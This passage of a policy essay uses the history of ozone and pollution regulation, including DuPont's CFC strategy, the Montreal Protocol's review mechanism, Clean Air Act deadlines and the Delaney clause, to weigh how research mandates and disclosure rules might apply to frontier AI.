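Science was part of the reason. That summer two DuPont scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company also followed its economic interests. It expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and CFCs had become a poor business. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal, so a rule would create the market for them.

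DuPont wanted that rule to be international. US producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market through the American aerosol ban, because European companies could go on selling. As late as 1987 DuPont told Congress that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace. Similarly, the AI companies want one national law in place of many state laws.

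Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine months after formal negotiations began, and it took effect in January 1989 (National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024)). The treaty required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole when the negotiations started, so governments acted on a risk that no one had fully explained.

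The ozone case is therefore evidence against the idea that an industry's call for research necessarily leads to a long wait for rules. It is only one case, and a famous success, but it suggests asking whether a company would earn more after a rule than before it. DuPont had substitutes for CFCs to sell, while most coal-burning utilities in the 1980s had nothing comparable, and their position hardly changed.

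### Laws that tie research to a decision

Unlike the American research acts, the Montreal Protocol also had a mechanism for reviewing and tightening its limits. Expert panels must review the science and technology at least every four years, and member countries can then tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, urged governments to start the first review immediately. Countries soon moved from halving CFC production to ending it, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) cautions that the pace of these revisions depended largely on how quickly companies developed and adopted replacements. DuPont alone committed more than $45 million to that work in 1989.

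A simpler method is to set a deadline for a decision. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national limits for common air pollutants every five years. The agency revised its limits for airborne particles in 1987 but missed the next deadline. The American Lung Association sued, a court imposed a timetable, and in 1997 the EPA issued its first limits for fine particles, the kind that turned out to matter most in acid rain pollution. The decision came five years late, but the deadline worked because a group outside the government could enforce it.

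Congress can also specify what happens if an agency does nothing. In 1984 it gave the EPA a series of deadlines, the last in May 1990, for setting treatment standards for hazardous wastes. If the agency missed the last deadline, burying any waste that still lacked a standard would become illegal. This gave companies that produced waste a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency met the deadline. But it had worked in haste, and a court threw out some of the standards in 1992.

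An automatic trigger goes further by requiring a rule once scientists make a particular finding. The Delaney clause, part of a 1958 food law, forbids any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977 a Canadian study reported bladder cancer in rats that had eaten large amounts of the sweetener saccharin, and the FDA proposed a ban. Dieters and diabetics protested, so Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. Researchers later found that the cancers came from a process in rats that doesn't seem to occur in people, and the label requirement ended in 2000. A trigger prevents regulators from studying a question endlessly, but it can require a rule based on misleading evidence, and legislators may then override it.

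Governments can also make companies supply the research. In 1988 Congress ordered a review of older pesticides and required their makers to pay for any missing safety studies or lose permission to sell them. Many makers withdrew products rather than pay. The EPA was supposed to finish the review by 1997 but took until 2008. Even so, the pesticide makers had far more reason to produce data than the companies in the EPA's voluntary nanotechnology programme.

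### Where AI differs

AI changes faster than the hazards these laws addressed. If the White House had begun a ten-year AI research programme in 2016, modelled on the acid rain programme, it would have ended this year, and its designers would have chosen its questions two years before OpenAI trained its first GPT model. Even reviews every four years, as under the ozone treaty, would be slow for AI. The people advising federal agencies already rely on unfinished science. Tran and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the research articles cited in comments on AI were preprints when the comments were submitted. The speed of change makes a fixed technical standard riskier, because it may be obsolete before it takes effect, but it also makes a long period of study less useful.

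AI companies also control more of the evidence than companies did in the acid rain and recombinant DNA cases. Anyone could collect rain in New Hampshire, and any competent laboratory could feed *E. coli* to mice. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company offers it to the public, although many companies' terms of service let them ban a researcher who deliberately breaks a model's safeguards. Outsiders can't see models in development, internal test results or most incidents unless the company discloses them, and public funding doesn't give researchers access that a company refuses. An AI research programme may therefore need a disclosure rule to succeed, and a government that funds the research but postpones the rule could learn little from it.

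Finally, a few firms lead AI development. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that this concentration, together with rapid change and the companies' superior knowledge, makes regulatory capture more likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that doctors, teachers, lawyers and media companies threatened by AI would also try to sway a central regulator. Having few firms can also make rules easier to carry out. This helped the CFC treaty, since a handful of producers made most of the chemicals, and a disclosure law for frontier AI needs to reach only a few developers. But the CFC producers could sell a substitute, and a rule made customers buy it. No AI company yet has a safer product whose sales depend on a ban on a more dangerous one, though a company ahead on safety could gain from strict tests that its rivals would fail.
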